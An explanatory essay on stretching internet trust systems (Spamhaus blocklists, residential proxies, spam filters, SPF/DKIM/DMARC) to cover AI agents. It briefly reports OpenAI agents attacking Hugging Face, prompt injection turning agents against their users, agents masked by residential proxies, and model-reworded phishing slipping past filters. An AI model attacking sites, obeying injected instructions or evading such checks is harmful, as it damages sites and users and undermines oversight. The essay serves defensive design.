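# Using existing internet trust systems to police AI agents

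## What trust systems do and why AI agents strain them

Most messages on the internet come from strangers. A mail server accepts connections from machines it has never dealt with, and a shop's website answers anyone who asks for a page. Since the 1990s, engineers have built shared systems that help the receiving side decide whom to deal with. This trust infrastructure includes published lists of addresses that send spam, certificates that tie a website's name to a cryptographic key, and directories of search engine crawlers.

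Nearly all internet trust systems are older than AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions online, such as browsing, logging in, buying or publishing. An agent can book a flight on the same airline website that a person uses. The airline has to use tools designed for people, spammers and simple scripts to decide how to treat the agent.

### What reaches a site with each request

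To open a page, a browser sends the site a short block of text, and the site sends the page back. Sites rely heavily on three pieces of information to tell visitors apart.

The IP address is the number to which the site sends its reply. Public records show which network holds the number, so a site can usually tell a home broadband line from a rented server in a data centre. The records do not show who is using the address. Internet providers reassign addresses, and a whole office or mobile network may share one. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore warn in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that an address may not reliably identify a single agent, and that a site that blocks the address also blocks everyone else using it.

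The User-Agent string is a line of text that names the visiting software, for example a version of the Chrome browser. Any program can send any string, and nothing checks it. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 78.6% of bot requests were labeled as Chrome, compared with 68.3% of human requests. Some of those bot requests presumably did come from Chrome, since an automated program can control a real copy of the browser. Even an accurate string is therefore little help to a site trying to determine whether a visitor is a person.

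A login cookie is text that a site sends to the browser after a user logs in, and that the browser returns with every later request. It is the strongest evidence of the three because an outsider cannot easily guess it. But it shows only that the request comes from software that holds the cookie. If a customer logs in and then lets an agent take over the browser, the cookie stays the same.

None of this tells the site who gave the instructions, what those instructions were, or whether anyone is watching. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the problem as one of intermediaries: agents act for millions of people, and the user drops out of view before the request arrives. (Cloudflare is a company that relays and filters traffic on behalf of websites, and it sells tools for controlling bots.)

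### Who stands behind a request

When a traveller tells an AI assistant to find the cheapest return flight to New York, she is the user. The agent is the AI system that opens the airline's pages, the operator is the company that runs the agent, and the site is the airline's website. One person can be both user and operator, such as a programmer who runs open-source agent software on a laptop.

The operator of an older bot was normally also its user. Lee's *The age of agents* gives the example of GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect web pages. It does one repetitive job for OpenAI, so a site that knows who operates it also knows who it works for. An agent, however, takes its goal from whoever is using it at the time. Two copies of the same operator's agent might visit a ticket seller at the same time, one to buy seats for a family and the other to buy forty for resale. Chan and colleagues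 use the term "agent instance" for the model as it runs for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory, and they note that two instances of the same model may justify different treatment.

Where the agent runs also matters. Some agents run on the operator's side, in a remote browser in a data centre. Lee's examples are ChatGPT agent and the browser services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Others run on the user's machine, sometimes in a browser where the user is already logged in.

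| | Person at a browser | Agent on the operator's servers | Agent in the user's own browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Home, office or mobile network | Usually a data centre | Same as the person's |
| User-Agent string | The browser's name | Whatever the operator chooses | The browser's name |
| Login cookie | From the user's login | Only if the user logs in through the remote browser or hands over access | Same as the person's |
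| Who can watch and stop it | The user | The operator, and often the user | The user, and sometimes the operator |

The last column is the hard case for a site because the agent and its user look identical on these three signals. Whether anyone else can supervise such an agent depends on its design. Many such agents send each step to a model on a company's servers, and that company can keep a log or cut the agent off. If the model runs on the user's machine too, no intermediary can monitor the agent, as Chan and colleagues point out.

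### Four tests for a trust system

A system that helps strangers decide whom to trust has to do four things, and each is a test of how well the system copes with AI agents.

*Identification* means telling one party from another and recognising the same party when it returns. A licence plate does this for cars. A witness who notes the number does not need to know the driver, because someone else can look the driver up.

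*Judgement of behaviour* means deciding whether a party is safe to deal with based on its current and past actions, as a lender does when reading an applicant's repayment history. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, divide it into risk and trust. Risk is the chance that a particular action is harmful, and it may pass quickly. Trust builds up over time and rests on reputation. Most people would open the door to a neighbour ringing frantically at midnight, but not to a stranger doing the same.

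*Enforcement* means acting on the judgement. Nightclub door staff, for example, can turn away a banned customer, which works as long as the club has no unguarded side entrance.

*Correction* covers both withdrawing trust that is no longer warranted and repairing mistakes. A bank withdraws trust when it cancels a stolen card, and it repairs a mistake when it unfreezes the account of a customer whose holiday spending looked like fraud.

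Passing one test is little evidence of passing the others. A licence plate identifies who is responsible for a car but doesn't predict how the car will behave. In 2026 OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) observe that the attack was eventually traceable to OpenAI, and worry about future attackers who leave no such trail. Even in this case, OpenAI was identified only after the damage had been done.

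### Building the safeguards outside the agent

Most safety research on agents tries to change the agent itself, for instance by training it to follow its user's instructions or resist manipulation. Chan and colleagues argue that this will not be enough. They propose "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with everyone else. They compare it to the traffic lights and speed cameras that supplement driver training.

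They give this infrastructure three functions. *Attribution* connects actions and properties to particular agents, users or other parties. It includes binding an agent to a legal person, giving each instance an identifier, and certifying claims about what the agent can do or how it behaves. *Interaction* covers the rules and channels through which agents deal with others. For example, a site might give agents a separate entrance and close it when a malicious prompt starts spreading from agent to agent, without interrupting human customers. Interaction also includes an oversight layer, which lets a person or a monitoring program reject an action before it takes effect. *Response* means detecting and remedying harm, through incident reports and "rollbacks" that void what an agent has done.

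Much of this could build on existing tools. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments. A block of IP addresses reserved for agents could serve as the separate entrance. OAuth, a standard that lets people use an account at one service to log in to another, already ties actions to accounts. But Chan and colleagues note that these tools have limits. An OAuth token works for a single service, so it cannot link one agent's actions across different sites or link an agent to the helper agents it creates. Some harms, such as physical injuries, cannot be reversed the way payments can, and easy reversals may give users less reason to supervise their agents.

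Attribution corresponds closely to the test of identification, interaction to enforcement, and response to correction. No function is devoted to judging behaviour, which is covered only partly, by certificates and incident reports, and the paper concedes that meaningful guarantees about an AI system's behaviour may not be technically possible. The paper catalogues designs but reports no trials of them, so it supports the claim that old tools could be extended to AI agents but leaves open how well they would work.

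Another reason to extend existing systems is that they already have users, but an extension also inherits their flaws. For example, networks tell one another where to send traffic through the Border Gateway Protocol, which does not verify their announcements. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider, trying to block YouTube at home, accidentally sent out a false route and brought YouTube down worldwide. Engineers have since designed a version that verifies routes, but networks have been slow to adopt it. Chan and colleagues use this example to show how hard it is to replace a flawed standard once everyone depends on it.

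### How much of the traffic is automated

In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken humans online, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* (2026). In March he had not expected this until the end of 2027, Fortune (2026) reports. When The Next Web published *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web*, Cloudflare attributed nearly 58% of webpage requests to bots.

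The word "webpage" matters because Cloudflare's published comparison, by default, counts only requests for the pages themselves. It leaves out images, scripts and API calls, which are direct exchanges between programs. TechnologyChecker found in Cloudflare's data that bots made up 35.5% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier. Cloudflare scores requests on how human they look and, according to its *Glossary*, counts those scoring from 1 to 29 as bots. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear say in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network.

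*Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, calls the announcement a trick on these grounds. The complaint is fair when applied to the phrase "human traffic online". But the narrower count is arguably a better measure of who is visiting websites, because a person who opens a single page sets off dozens of requests for pictures and scripts that many bots never make. Both shares also depend on how traffic is measured. TechnologyChecker noticed that the all-requests figure jumped by about two points on 24 September 2026, on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and suspects that Cloudflare changed how it classifies traffic.

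Agents are a small but fast-growing part of the total. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) calls them the fastest-growing part of automated traffic. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, analysed more than a quadrillion online interactions from 2025 and found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew roughly eighty-fold in a year (7,851%), while traffic from scrapers, which copy content for immediate use, grew by 597%. But the agents' growth started from a very small base, since *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same research, puts them at only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic.

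These counts probably miss some agents. Cloudflare's separate figures for AI bots rely on a public list of User-Agent names, and an agent running in a customer's own Chrome browser sends Chrome's User-Agent name.

### What older systems take for granted

Designers of the older systems could assume that an abuser was either a person or a simple script. A site then needed only to tell people from machines, and for a long time the working rule was to treat machines as bad. Lee and Elmore describe visits that no longer fit this division, such as one where a shopper browses a store, hands the checkout to an AI assistant, and then takes over again. Cloudflare's Precursor, a script that studies cursor movements and similar signals throughout a visit, made 206 million evaluations in one 24-hour period. The company reports that control often passed from human to agent and back within a session, and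 that suspicious behaviour often began partway through. A check made only at the start of a visit would miss both. Lee and Elmore do not give an error rate for Precursor, so its results are better evidence that these patterns occur than of how often they do.

Trust systems also assume that defenders can respond before abusers change tactics. A blocklist works if its maintainers can notice an abuser, publish the address and have others act on it in time. This is feasible against people, who tire, and simple scripts, which repeat themselves until their authors rewrite them. According to Lee and Elmore, bots now adapt within hours or even minutes, too fast for Cloudflare's old practice of releasing its detection model in numbered versions. They add that a predictable refusal helps attackers, who can try variations until one gets through. Cloudflare therefore plans to choose at random whether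 to block, challenge or admit a suspected bot. That may slow attackers down, but it would also make sites respond unpredictably to visitors who are wrongly suspected.

Reputation depends most on the assumption that a party's character is stable. A record of good conduct is useful because the party that earned it will probably keep acting in much the same way. Hadfield and colleagues point out that AI agents can split into separate versions, be copied or merge, and that an identity system would have to handle agents that last 20 milliseconds as well as ones that last 20 years. An operator can also replace an agent's underlying model overnight and keep the agent's name. Even without any such change, a hidden instruction on a web page (a prompt injection) can make a well-behaved agent act against its user in the middle of a task.

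Copying has one advantage for whoever keeps the records. Identical copies of an agent share their weaknesses, so what a site learns about one copy applies to the others far more than what it learns about one person applies to another. An operator that repairs a fault can also repair it in every copy it runs. To apply what it learned about one copy to another, a site would have to know that the two visitors were copies of the same agent, which IP addresses, User-Agent strings and cookies do not reveal.

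## Blocklists of internet addresses

In 1997 two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began keeping a list of IP addresses that had sent them spam. Other network managers heard about the list and wanted to refuse traffic from the same addresses. According to *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010), the two soon found that they could share the list conveniently by publishing it through the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns names such as example.com into IP addresses. Other people copied the method, and mail servers still use it.

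Spamhaus, one of the best-known blocklist operators, says its data protects billions of mailboxes. Its main lists identify senders by IP address alone, so they are a good test of how much one can learn about an AI agent from its address.

### A lookup, step by step

Suppose a machine at the address 192.0.2.99 connects to a company's mail server to deliver a message. The company uses Zen, which combines several Spamhaus lists.

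1. The mail server reverses the four numbers in the address, which gives 99.2.0.192.
2. It appends the list's domain, which gives 99.2.0.192.zen.spamhaus.org.
3. It asks the DNS for the IP address that belongs to this name, as if it were looking up a website.
4. If 192.0.2.99 is not on the list, the DNS replies that the name does not exist, and the server carries on with the delivery.
5. If 192.0.2.99 is on the list, the reply is a code that looks like an IP address, such as 127.0.0.2. The server then normally refuses the connection, before it has received the message.

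The numbers need reversing because an IP address starts with its broadest part and a DNS name ends with it. Once they are reversed, a list-keeper can use a single entry to cover all 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2.

The code indicates the reason for the listing. According to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*, 127.0.0.2 stands for a known source of spam, 127.0.0.4 for a compromised machine, and 127.0.0.10 or 127.0.0.11 for a range that should not send mail directly. The sending server receives an error message, so an honest sender can learn that something went wrong.

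Under the convention that Levine describes, a mail server treats any answer from a blocklist as a match. But Spamhaus also returns error codes, for example when a query arrives through a public DNS service. A mail server that does not recognise these codes will treat every sender as listed and reject all incoming mail.

### How addresses get on and off

The lists rest on different kinds of evidence, and they differ in how easily an address can leave.

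| List | What it contains | Who adds an address | How an address comes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) | Known spam sources and the services that support them | Spamhaus researchers | The network's owner asks, and Spamhaus decides |
| Exploits Blocklist (XBL) | Machines infected with malware | Automated tools that watch mail traffic | The entry expires, or someone asks for earlier removal |
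| Policy Blocklist (PBL) | Ranges that should not send mail directly, such as home broadband | Internet providers and Spamhaus | The administrator of a mail server requests an exception online |
| Do Not Route or Peer (DROP) | Hijacked ranges and other highly malicious networks | Spamhaus researchers | The rightful owner clears up the situation |

The SBL holds 30,000 to 40,000 listings, some of which cover whole ranges of addresses. Researchers judge a sender only by whether its messages are unsolicited and sent in bulk, not by whether the content is legal. The XBL relies partly on spam traps, which are email addresses that no person uses, so any mail they receive is unwanted. A PBL entry records that a home connection should deliver mail only through its provider's server, and does not imply wrongdoing.

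List-keepers also have to decide how long an entry should last. Hansteen (2018), in *Badness, Enumerated by Robots*, describes a list he runs largely by script. A machine that tries to send mail to one of his trap addresses goes on the list for 24 hours. He once favoured the same period for machines that guess passwords, but his logs filled up with attackers who had merely slowed down, so he extended that period to 28 days. Longer-lasting entries catch slower attackers, but they also increase the risk that a provider will give the address to somebody else before the entry expires.

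### The hijacked ranges of November 2026

Spammers constantly need new addresses because a listed one soon loses its value to them. Spamhaus (2016) reported that many were turning to hijacking, which means taking over address ranges that their owners aren't using. The hijacker claims the range's traffic through the same kind of unverified routing announcement that took YouTube offline in 2008.

Spamhaus' *The NTT network that isn't NTT*, published on 4 December 2026, describes a current case of address hijacking. In October someone renamed a small network registered to a British company "NTT-Communications-Corporation", after the Japanese telecoms group. From 9 November long-dormant address ranges began to reappear on the internet through this network, some for only a few hours. The ranges held about 150,000 addresses, most of them in two blocks that belong to Siemens. Spamhaus noticed because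 it monitors every large block that appears or reappears in the routing tables. Touil (2026) reports in *Spamhaus Lists 150,000 Hijacked IPs From a Fake NTT Network* that Spamhaus put the addresses on the SBL and DROP.

Spamhaus sent notices on 12 November, three days after the first ranges appeared. That is quick for an investigation, but too slow for a range that is active for only an afternoon. The notices went to Siemens, to the network that connected the impostor to the internet, and to Cogent, a large carrier further up the chain. None of them had replied by 4 December. The listing could protect mail servers that use Spamhaus's data even if nobody else cooperated, but it could not take the addresses back from the hijacker.

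### How accurate the lists are

A blocklist can miss abusers and include innocent parties, so researchers need several measures to compare lists. One study summarised in *Survey and Analysis of DNS Filtering Components* (2024) compares them by size, speed, accuracy, the share of threats they cover, and the number of entries that appear on no other list.

That last measure matters because two lists may catch entirely different things. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared three free lists of harmful domain names with the names that real users looked up in June 2025. A list of phishing and scam sites and a list of malware sites had no matches in common, so a network that relied on only one would have missed everything the other caught. Some of this gap is expected because the two lists cover different threats, and lists of IP addresses might overlap more.

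*Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023) compared daily downloads of several popular address lists with the traffic observed on the same day. One list, from the intrusion-detection tool Snort, held 812 addresses and changed by about 3% a day. Another, Emerging Threats, covered millions, because some of its entries cover blocks of 65,536 addresses. A list that broad will catch more abusers but will probably also block more bystanders. The study checked its results against cloud-based security services, which are themselves a kind of blocklist, so agreement with them is only weak evidence that an address deserved its listing.

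Spamhaus advertises "extremely low false positives" for the SBL when mail servers combine it with other data, but gives no rate. Even an excellent record in email would be a poor guide to how the lists would perform on websites. Legitimate mail comes from a limited number of mail servers, so a mail server can reject home connections without losing much of it, but most legitimate website visitors use those connections. Spamhaus therefore tells sites not to use the PBL to block visitors. It also warns that a site that uses the XBL will probably block the wrong person, since home internet addresses are reassigned and the owner of the infected device may have moved to another one. Its advice is mixed, however, because its general guidance suggests the SBL and XBL as a defence against comment spam and click fraud.

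### One address, hundreds of users

Spamhaus' *The conundrum that is the modern use of NAT* (2024) calls address sharing a problem for both users and blocklist maintainers. Agents that run on an operator's servers worsen this problem, because Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) predicts that they will concentrate more traffic on fewer addresses. When Cloudflare detects an attack, it often blocks all further requests from the same source. If that source is an agent platform, the block could shut out every honest user.

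Suppose a platform has 10,000 users and sends their requests through 20 addresses, so that 500 users share each one. One user attacks a site, and a blocklist operator adds that user's address to the list. Sites that use the list then block the attacker and 499 innocent users, about 5% of the platform's customers.

The outcome is worse if the platform picks an address at random for each session. The abuser then has a 95% chance of returning through an address that is not on the list, while one in 20 of everyone else's sessions fails. If the list-keeper keeps adding addresses as the abuser reappears, it will eventually block all 10,000 users.

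A few more abusers are enough to affect most of the addresses, even if each user keeps the same address. If 20 of the 10,000 users are abusers, scattered at random, they will on average affect 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 12.8, of the addresses. Listing all of these would cut off roughly 6,400 innocent people to stop 20. A careful list-keeper might well list none of them, which would make a large platform a good place for abusers to hide.

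Sites often use other clues to tell apart visitors who share an address, such as small differences between their browsers. Cloudflare notes that these clues also become less useful when all of a platform's agents run on the same software and hardware. The newer addressing system, IPv6, has enough addresses for a platform to give each user their own. Listing an address would then affect only the abuser, but sites could also use the addresses to track each user across the web. If the platform changed the addresses regularly to prevent this, abusers would get a clean record each time. Cloudflare would rather use anonymous tokens, which let sites limit individual users without identifying them.

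### Renting a stranger's connection

An operator that wants to avoid blocks can use residential proxies instead of a data centre. A residential proxy is a device on a home or mobile connection that relays other people's traffic, so the traffic appears to come from that connection. According to Layer3 Intel's *Is my network a residential proxy?*, devices join these networks through free VPNs, browser extensions, apps that pay people for spare bandwidth, and code embedded in other software. In Bitter's experience, described in *Let's talk about the danger of residential proxy networks* (2022), the owner is usually entirely unaware of this.

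Layer3 Intel, which tracks proxies, counts more than 70 million live proxy addresses. Spamhaus reports that in December 2025 a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) called Kimwolf infected more than two million Android TV devices through residential proxy software. *Reputation Radar #21* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the reputation-data company Reput.io, reports that an older botnet, BADBOX, returned for a third time in November 2026 and was supplying eleven residential proxy networks.

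For a blocklist, the speed at which proxy addresses change is a bigger problem than their number. *Reputation Radar #8* (2026) describes an investigation by the security firm Silent Push into two linked services, Peer2Profit and AstroProxy. Over three days, the investigators counted well over 100,000 addresses that customers' traffic came from, with about 1,000 new ones appearing every hour. At that rate, the pool would gain about 80 addresses in the five minutes between Spamhaus's rebuilds of the SBL. Faster publication would not help much, because somebody has to see abuse from an address before anyone can list it. By then the abuser may have switched to another household's address, and the listing affects the household whose address was used before.

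The name of a network's owner is no more reliable a guide. Layer3 Intel bought access from public proxy services and recorded where its traffic came out. *Reputation Radar #19* (2026) reports that between 5 October and 3 November 2026, the traffic came out 236 times on the network of the Executive Office of the President of the United States. It used six addresses there, which 28 proxy services offered, so anyone could have paid a few dollars to send a request that appeared to come from the White House. Layer3 suspects that the source was a single person's infected device.

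Some companies now list the proxies themselves, but they have the same problem with shared addresses. Spur's *Why might a residential IP be classified as a proxy?* explains that one device is enough to flag an address that a whole home or office uses, and that the label disappears some time after the activity stops. IPinfo, another such company, publishes the share of the past 90 days on which it saw an address in a proxy pool. Unlike a yes-or-no label, this lets a site treat an address that appeared once differently from one that appears daily. But IPinfo's *What to do if we flag your IP address* acknowledges that on a shared connection, a stranger's device may have caused the flag.

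These figures cover all customers of proxy services, including scrapers and people committing advertising fraud, so they do not measure how many AI agents use proxies. They suggest, however, that an operator can cheaply hide an agent among ordinary households.

### What agents could inherit from blocklists

Lists published through the DNS can cover more than IP addresses. Spamhaus' *Available Zones* includes lists of domain names, malicious files, email addresses and cryptocurrency wallets. One list contains domains that first appeared within the past 24 hours, with codes that give their age in hours. Receivers can use it to treat new domains with caution, which makes it harder for abusers to abandon a domain with a bad reputation and return under a new one. List-keepers could publish warnings about agents in the same way if agents had stable identifiers, such as the keys they use to sign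 requests. A site could then learn within minutes that an agent it had never dealt with had attacked someone else.

Each receiver also decides how to treat a listing. Levine describes mail servers that refuse any address on a chosen list, and others that count a listing as one factor in a score. An airline might refuse a listed agent at its payment page but still let it read the timetable. Receivers don't have to agree on a single authority first, and a list as small as Hansteen's can be useful to anyone who trusts its author.

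The pressure that blocklists put on hosting companies may be their most valuable feature to carry over to policing AI agents. When Spamhaus adds an address to the SBL, it notifies the network responsible for the address, and only that network can have the listing removed. If the network ignores notices for long enough, Spamhaus may extend the listing to more of the network's addresses, or to all of them. Spamhaus presents this as protection for its users, but it also gives the network's other customers a reason to complain to the network.

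When an agent runs on a company's servers, the operator is in the host's position. It can look up which of the 500 users behind an address sent the attack and close that one account. A notice to the operator, backed by the threat of a wider listing, would spare the other 499. This works only if the operator keeps records and has honest customers to lose. An agent running on its user's own machine through rented home connections may have no such operator. Even large networks do not always respond. In an older case, Spamhaus publicly named Verizon, which already had over 80 SBL listings, for carrying traffic for more than four million stolen addresses.

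### Complaints about list-keepers

The targets of this pressure can see it as bullying. In 2019 Elad Cohen complained on a mailing list for North American network operators that a hosting company, FDCServers, stopped carrying any address range that appeared on the SBL, whatever the reason. He said the company feared that Spamhaus would otherwise list all of its addresses, and called this a known "bullying tactic". Satchell (2019), who had handled abuse complaints at a web hosting company, replied in *Elad Cohen, show us!* that anyone who thought Spamhaus aggressive had never lived under SPEWS, an earlier blocklist. The exchange didn't settle whether the listings were fair, but if Cohen's account is right, the threat of being listed was very effective.

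Other complaints come from people who never sent any spam. Spamhaus usually replies that someone has misused a list or misread a message. It says that a PBL listing does not result from anything the user did, and that people whose mail bounces because of a listing usually just need to turn on the password check in their email program. It blames mail servers for error messages that mention Spamhaus without explaining this. It also says that removal is always free, that anyone who charges for it is running a scam, and that no consultant can speed it up. An administrator can take a genuine mail server off the PBL in about 15 minutes. The exception lasts a year, unless Spamhaus detects spam from the address sooner.

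These answers deal with mistakes better than with disputes. Spamhaus calls removal from the SBL its "sole decision", and a customer cannot apply directly if their hosting company refuses to request it. Spamhaus also sets conditions for senders in general. In November 2026 it began to phase in a rule that every address that sends mail must have matching DNS records, and it warns in its *Sender Guidelines* that senders who do not comply may be listed. The rule is reasonable enough, since spammers often neglect such records, but a private organisation has set it for much of the world's email.

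Using a blocklist is voluntary, which is the standard defence of blocklists, but Levine points out that whoever uses one hands part of the running of their server to the list-keeper. Some list-keepers who wanted to shut down have listed every address on the internet, and anyone still using their lists began refusing all mail. As a safeguard, Levine recommends that every list of IPv4 addresses contain 127.0.0.2 and never contain 127.0.0.1, so that a mail server can look up both from time to time and stop using a list that gives the wrong answer. The check catches a list that has broken down, but it doesn't show whether a particular listing is fair, and the sender who could dispute that listing has no say in which lists the receiver uses.

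## Spam filters and sender authentication in email

Email is probably the longest-running attempt to police automated senders. Providers rely on two main kinds of tool. Filters estimate whether the recipient wants a message, and authentication standards check which domain name it comes from. A mail server can use a blocklist to refuse a known spammer before the message arrives, but it has to let other senders' messages in and judge them one by one.

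### How a filter weighs words

A statistical filter learns from mail that people have already sorted. It counts how often each word appears in spam and in wanted mail, then combines the counts using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in:

odds of spam after reading = odds before reading × (how common word 1 is in spam ÷ how common it is in wanted mail) × (the same for word 2) × …

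Suppose half of a company's incoming mail is spam, so the odds that a new message is spam start at 1 to 1. The message contains the word "winner", which appears in 2% of spam and 0.1% of wanted mail. The word is 20 times as common in spam, so the odds rise to 20 to 1. The message also contains "meeting", which appears in 1% of spam and 5% of wanted mail, so the odds fall to 4 to 1. It also contains "unsubscribe", which appears in 30% of spam and 10% of wanted mail, and this raises the odds to 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%.

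The multiplication treats each word as separate evidence. Words tend to appear together, so the probabilities often come out too extreme, but the filter only needs to put the message on the right side of a threshold. Providers usually set that threshold high because losing a job offer is worse than deleting an advertisement. When a user reports spam or moves a message out of the spam folder, the filter gains another example to learn from.

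Large providers combine word counts with many other signals. Google said in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or money. At that rate, up to 15 million unwanted messages would still get through every day. The 99.9% figure doesn't count wanted mail that Gmail blocks by mistake.

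### When a language model writes the message

Word counts help identify spam because spammers write differently from other people, but a language model can remove many of the differences. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites an experiment in which spam detection accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites another, in which Gmail's filter and two other widely used filters became much less accurate after a language model reworded phishing messages.

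*SoK* (2025), a review of phishing by language models, tested ten existing detectors without retraining them, and nine did worse on model-written text. The detector that did best on human-written phishing fell from 0.78 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Some of the drop may be because the human-written and model-written messages came from different collections. But the study also found that persuasion had become a less useful clue. Human-written phishing used more persuasion than ordinary human-written messages, but this difference largely disappeared in model-written mail because the models had made the harmless messages more persuasive too.

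### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC prove

An email has two sender addresses, just as a letter can have one return address on the envelope and another on the letterhead. Mail servers use the envelope address, while most email programs show the reader only the second address, in the From line. The original mail system checked neither, so anyone could send a message that appeared to come from a bank. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) describes the three standards that engineers added later.

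With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the IP addresses that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the sending server's IP address is on the list for the domain on the envelope. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending side adds a digital signature that covers the message body and some of its headers. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that a domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the domain in the From line. It also lets the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail: deliver them anyway ("none"), treat them as spam ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject"). Receivers can send the owner reports of failures.

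| Standard | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The envelope domain allows this server to send its mail | Whether the From line is genuine |
| DKIM | The signing domain vouches for the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts | Whether the signing domain matches the From line |
| DMARC | SPF or DKIM passed for the domain in the From line | Who at that domain wrote the message, and whether it is honest |

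None of the three standards identifies a person. *Forward Pass* (2023) explains that attempts to authenticate individual senders have long struggled because nobody has found an effective way to tie people to cryptographic keys at scale. Passing the checks also doesn't show that the sender has good intentions. A fraudster who registers a domain that resembles a bank's can set up all three correctly, and mail from a hacked account at the real bank will normally also pass.

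### The bulk-sender rules of 2024

Authentication was largely voluntary for years. Länge and colleagues note that measurements before 2019 found DMARC on fewer than 5% of domains. In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that they would require it from bulk senders in 2024. Microsoft followed in May 2025.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A sender who does this once keeps the status permanently. Google counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains together, so a company cannot avoid the rules by splitting its mail among them. Bulk senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, although a DMARC policy of "none" is enough. Their marketing messages must also let recipients unsubscribe with one click.

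Senders must also watch their spam rate, the share of messages that users report as spam. Google tells them to keep it below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, which is 15 complaints per 5,000 messages. Senders above 0.3% lose access to Google's help with delivery problems until they have stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. Google phased in the penalties for breaking its rules and stepped up enforcement in November 2025, including by rejecting messages.

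Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% drop, according to Google figures relayed in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. An earlier rule requiring some form of authentication had already produced a 75% drop, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Outsiders cannot check these counts, but they can look up which domains publish DMARC records. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* found valid records on 29.1% of the top 1.8 million domains in 2023 and 52.1% in early 2026. EasyDMARC has a commercial interest in the standard, but independent data also show growth. Länge and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology scanned 100,000 popular domains daily from April to December 2025 and found that the share with DMARC rose from 55.6% to 58.4%.

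Many domain owners publish DMARC records without fully enforcing them. At the start of the Karlsruhe study, 51.2% of valid records gave recipients no protection, typically because the policy was "none". Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found 458,467 DMARC records among the top million domains in July 2026, of which only 46.9% fully enforced a stricter policy. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, was a bare starter policy that doesn't even request reports. The Internet Society, using a different sample, found enforcement at 64.0% of domains with DMARC, so the rate depends on which domains are counted. Berezin's explanation is that the 2024 rules asked only for a record, and many domain owners did no more than publish one.

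The providers could impose the rules because so many recipients use their services. In Berezin's data, Google and Microsoft receive the mail for 38.6% of the domains that accept any. Few businesses can do without that many readers. The closest equivalent for AI agents may be Cloudflare, because so many websites rely on it.

Strict checks also hurt some honest senders. Hager and Petrlic (2026) found that receivers were rejecting mail that met every requirement, because the DNS lookups behind the checks had failed.

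### Spammers authenticate too

*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) reports that in January 2020, 30.0% of clean messages passed DMARC, compared with 10.4% of phishing messages. Phishing emails have since passed at much higher rates. The security company Darktrace found that 62% of 17.8 million phishing emails passed, according to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *Darktrace Flags 32 Million Phishing Emails in 2025 as Identity Attacks Intensify* reports that Darktrace's figure for 2025 was 70% of more than 32 million. Darktrace sells email security and sees only its own customers' mail, so these shares may not hold elsewhere.

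Honest senders adopted the standards as well. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports, from Cloudflare data, that 89.26% of all scanned mail passed DMARC in the third quarter of 2026. The malicious share of that mail rose from 5.37% to 10.71% within a year. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found* describes another Cloudflare analysis, of 450 million emails, in which 46% failed DMARC, so the two samples are evidently very different.

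Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how these changes affected DMARC's value as evidence. In the 2020 data, a pass was 2.9 times as common in clean mail as in phishing, while the lack of a pass was only 1.3 times as common in phishing as in clean mail. Darktrace's 70% pass rate for phishing and TechnologyChecker's 89.26% for ordinary mail imply that a pass is now only about 1.3 times as common in ordinary mail, while the lack of one is about 2.8 times as common in phishing. The comparison mixes different companies' data, but the direction makes sense. As authentication spreads from a few honest senders to nearly all of them, a pass distinguishes them less and the lack of one becomes more suspicious.

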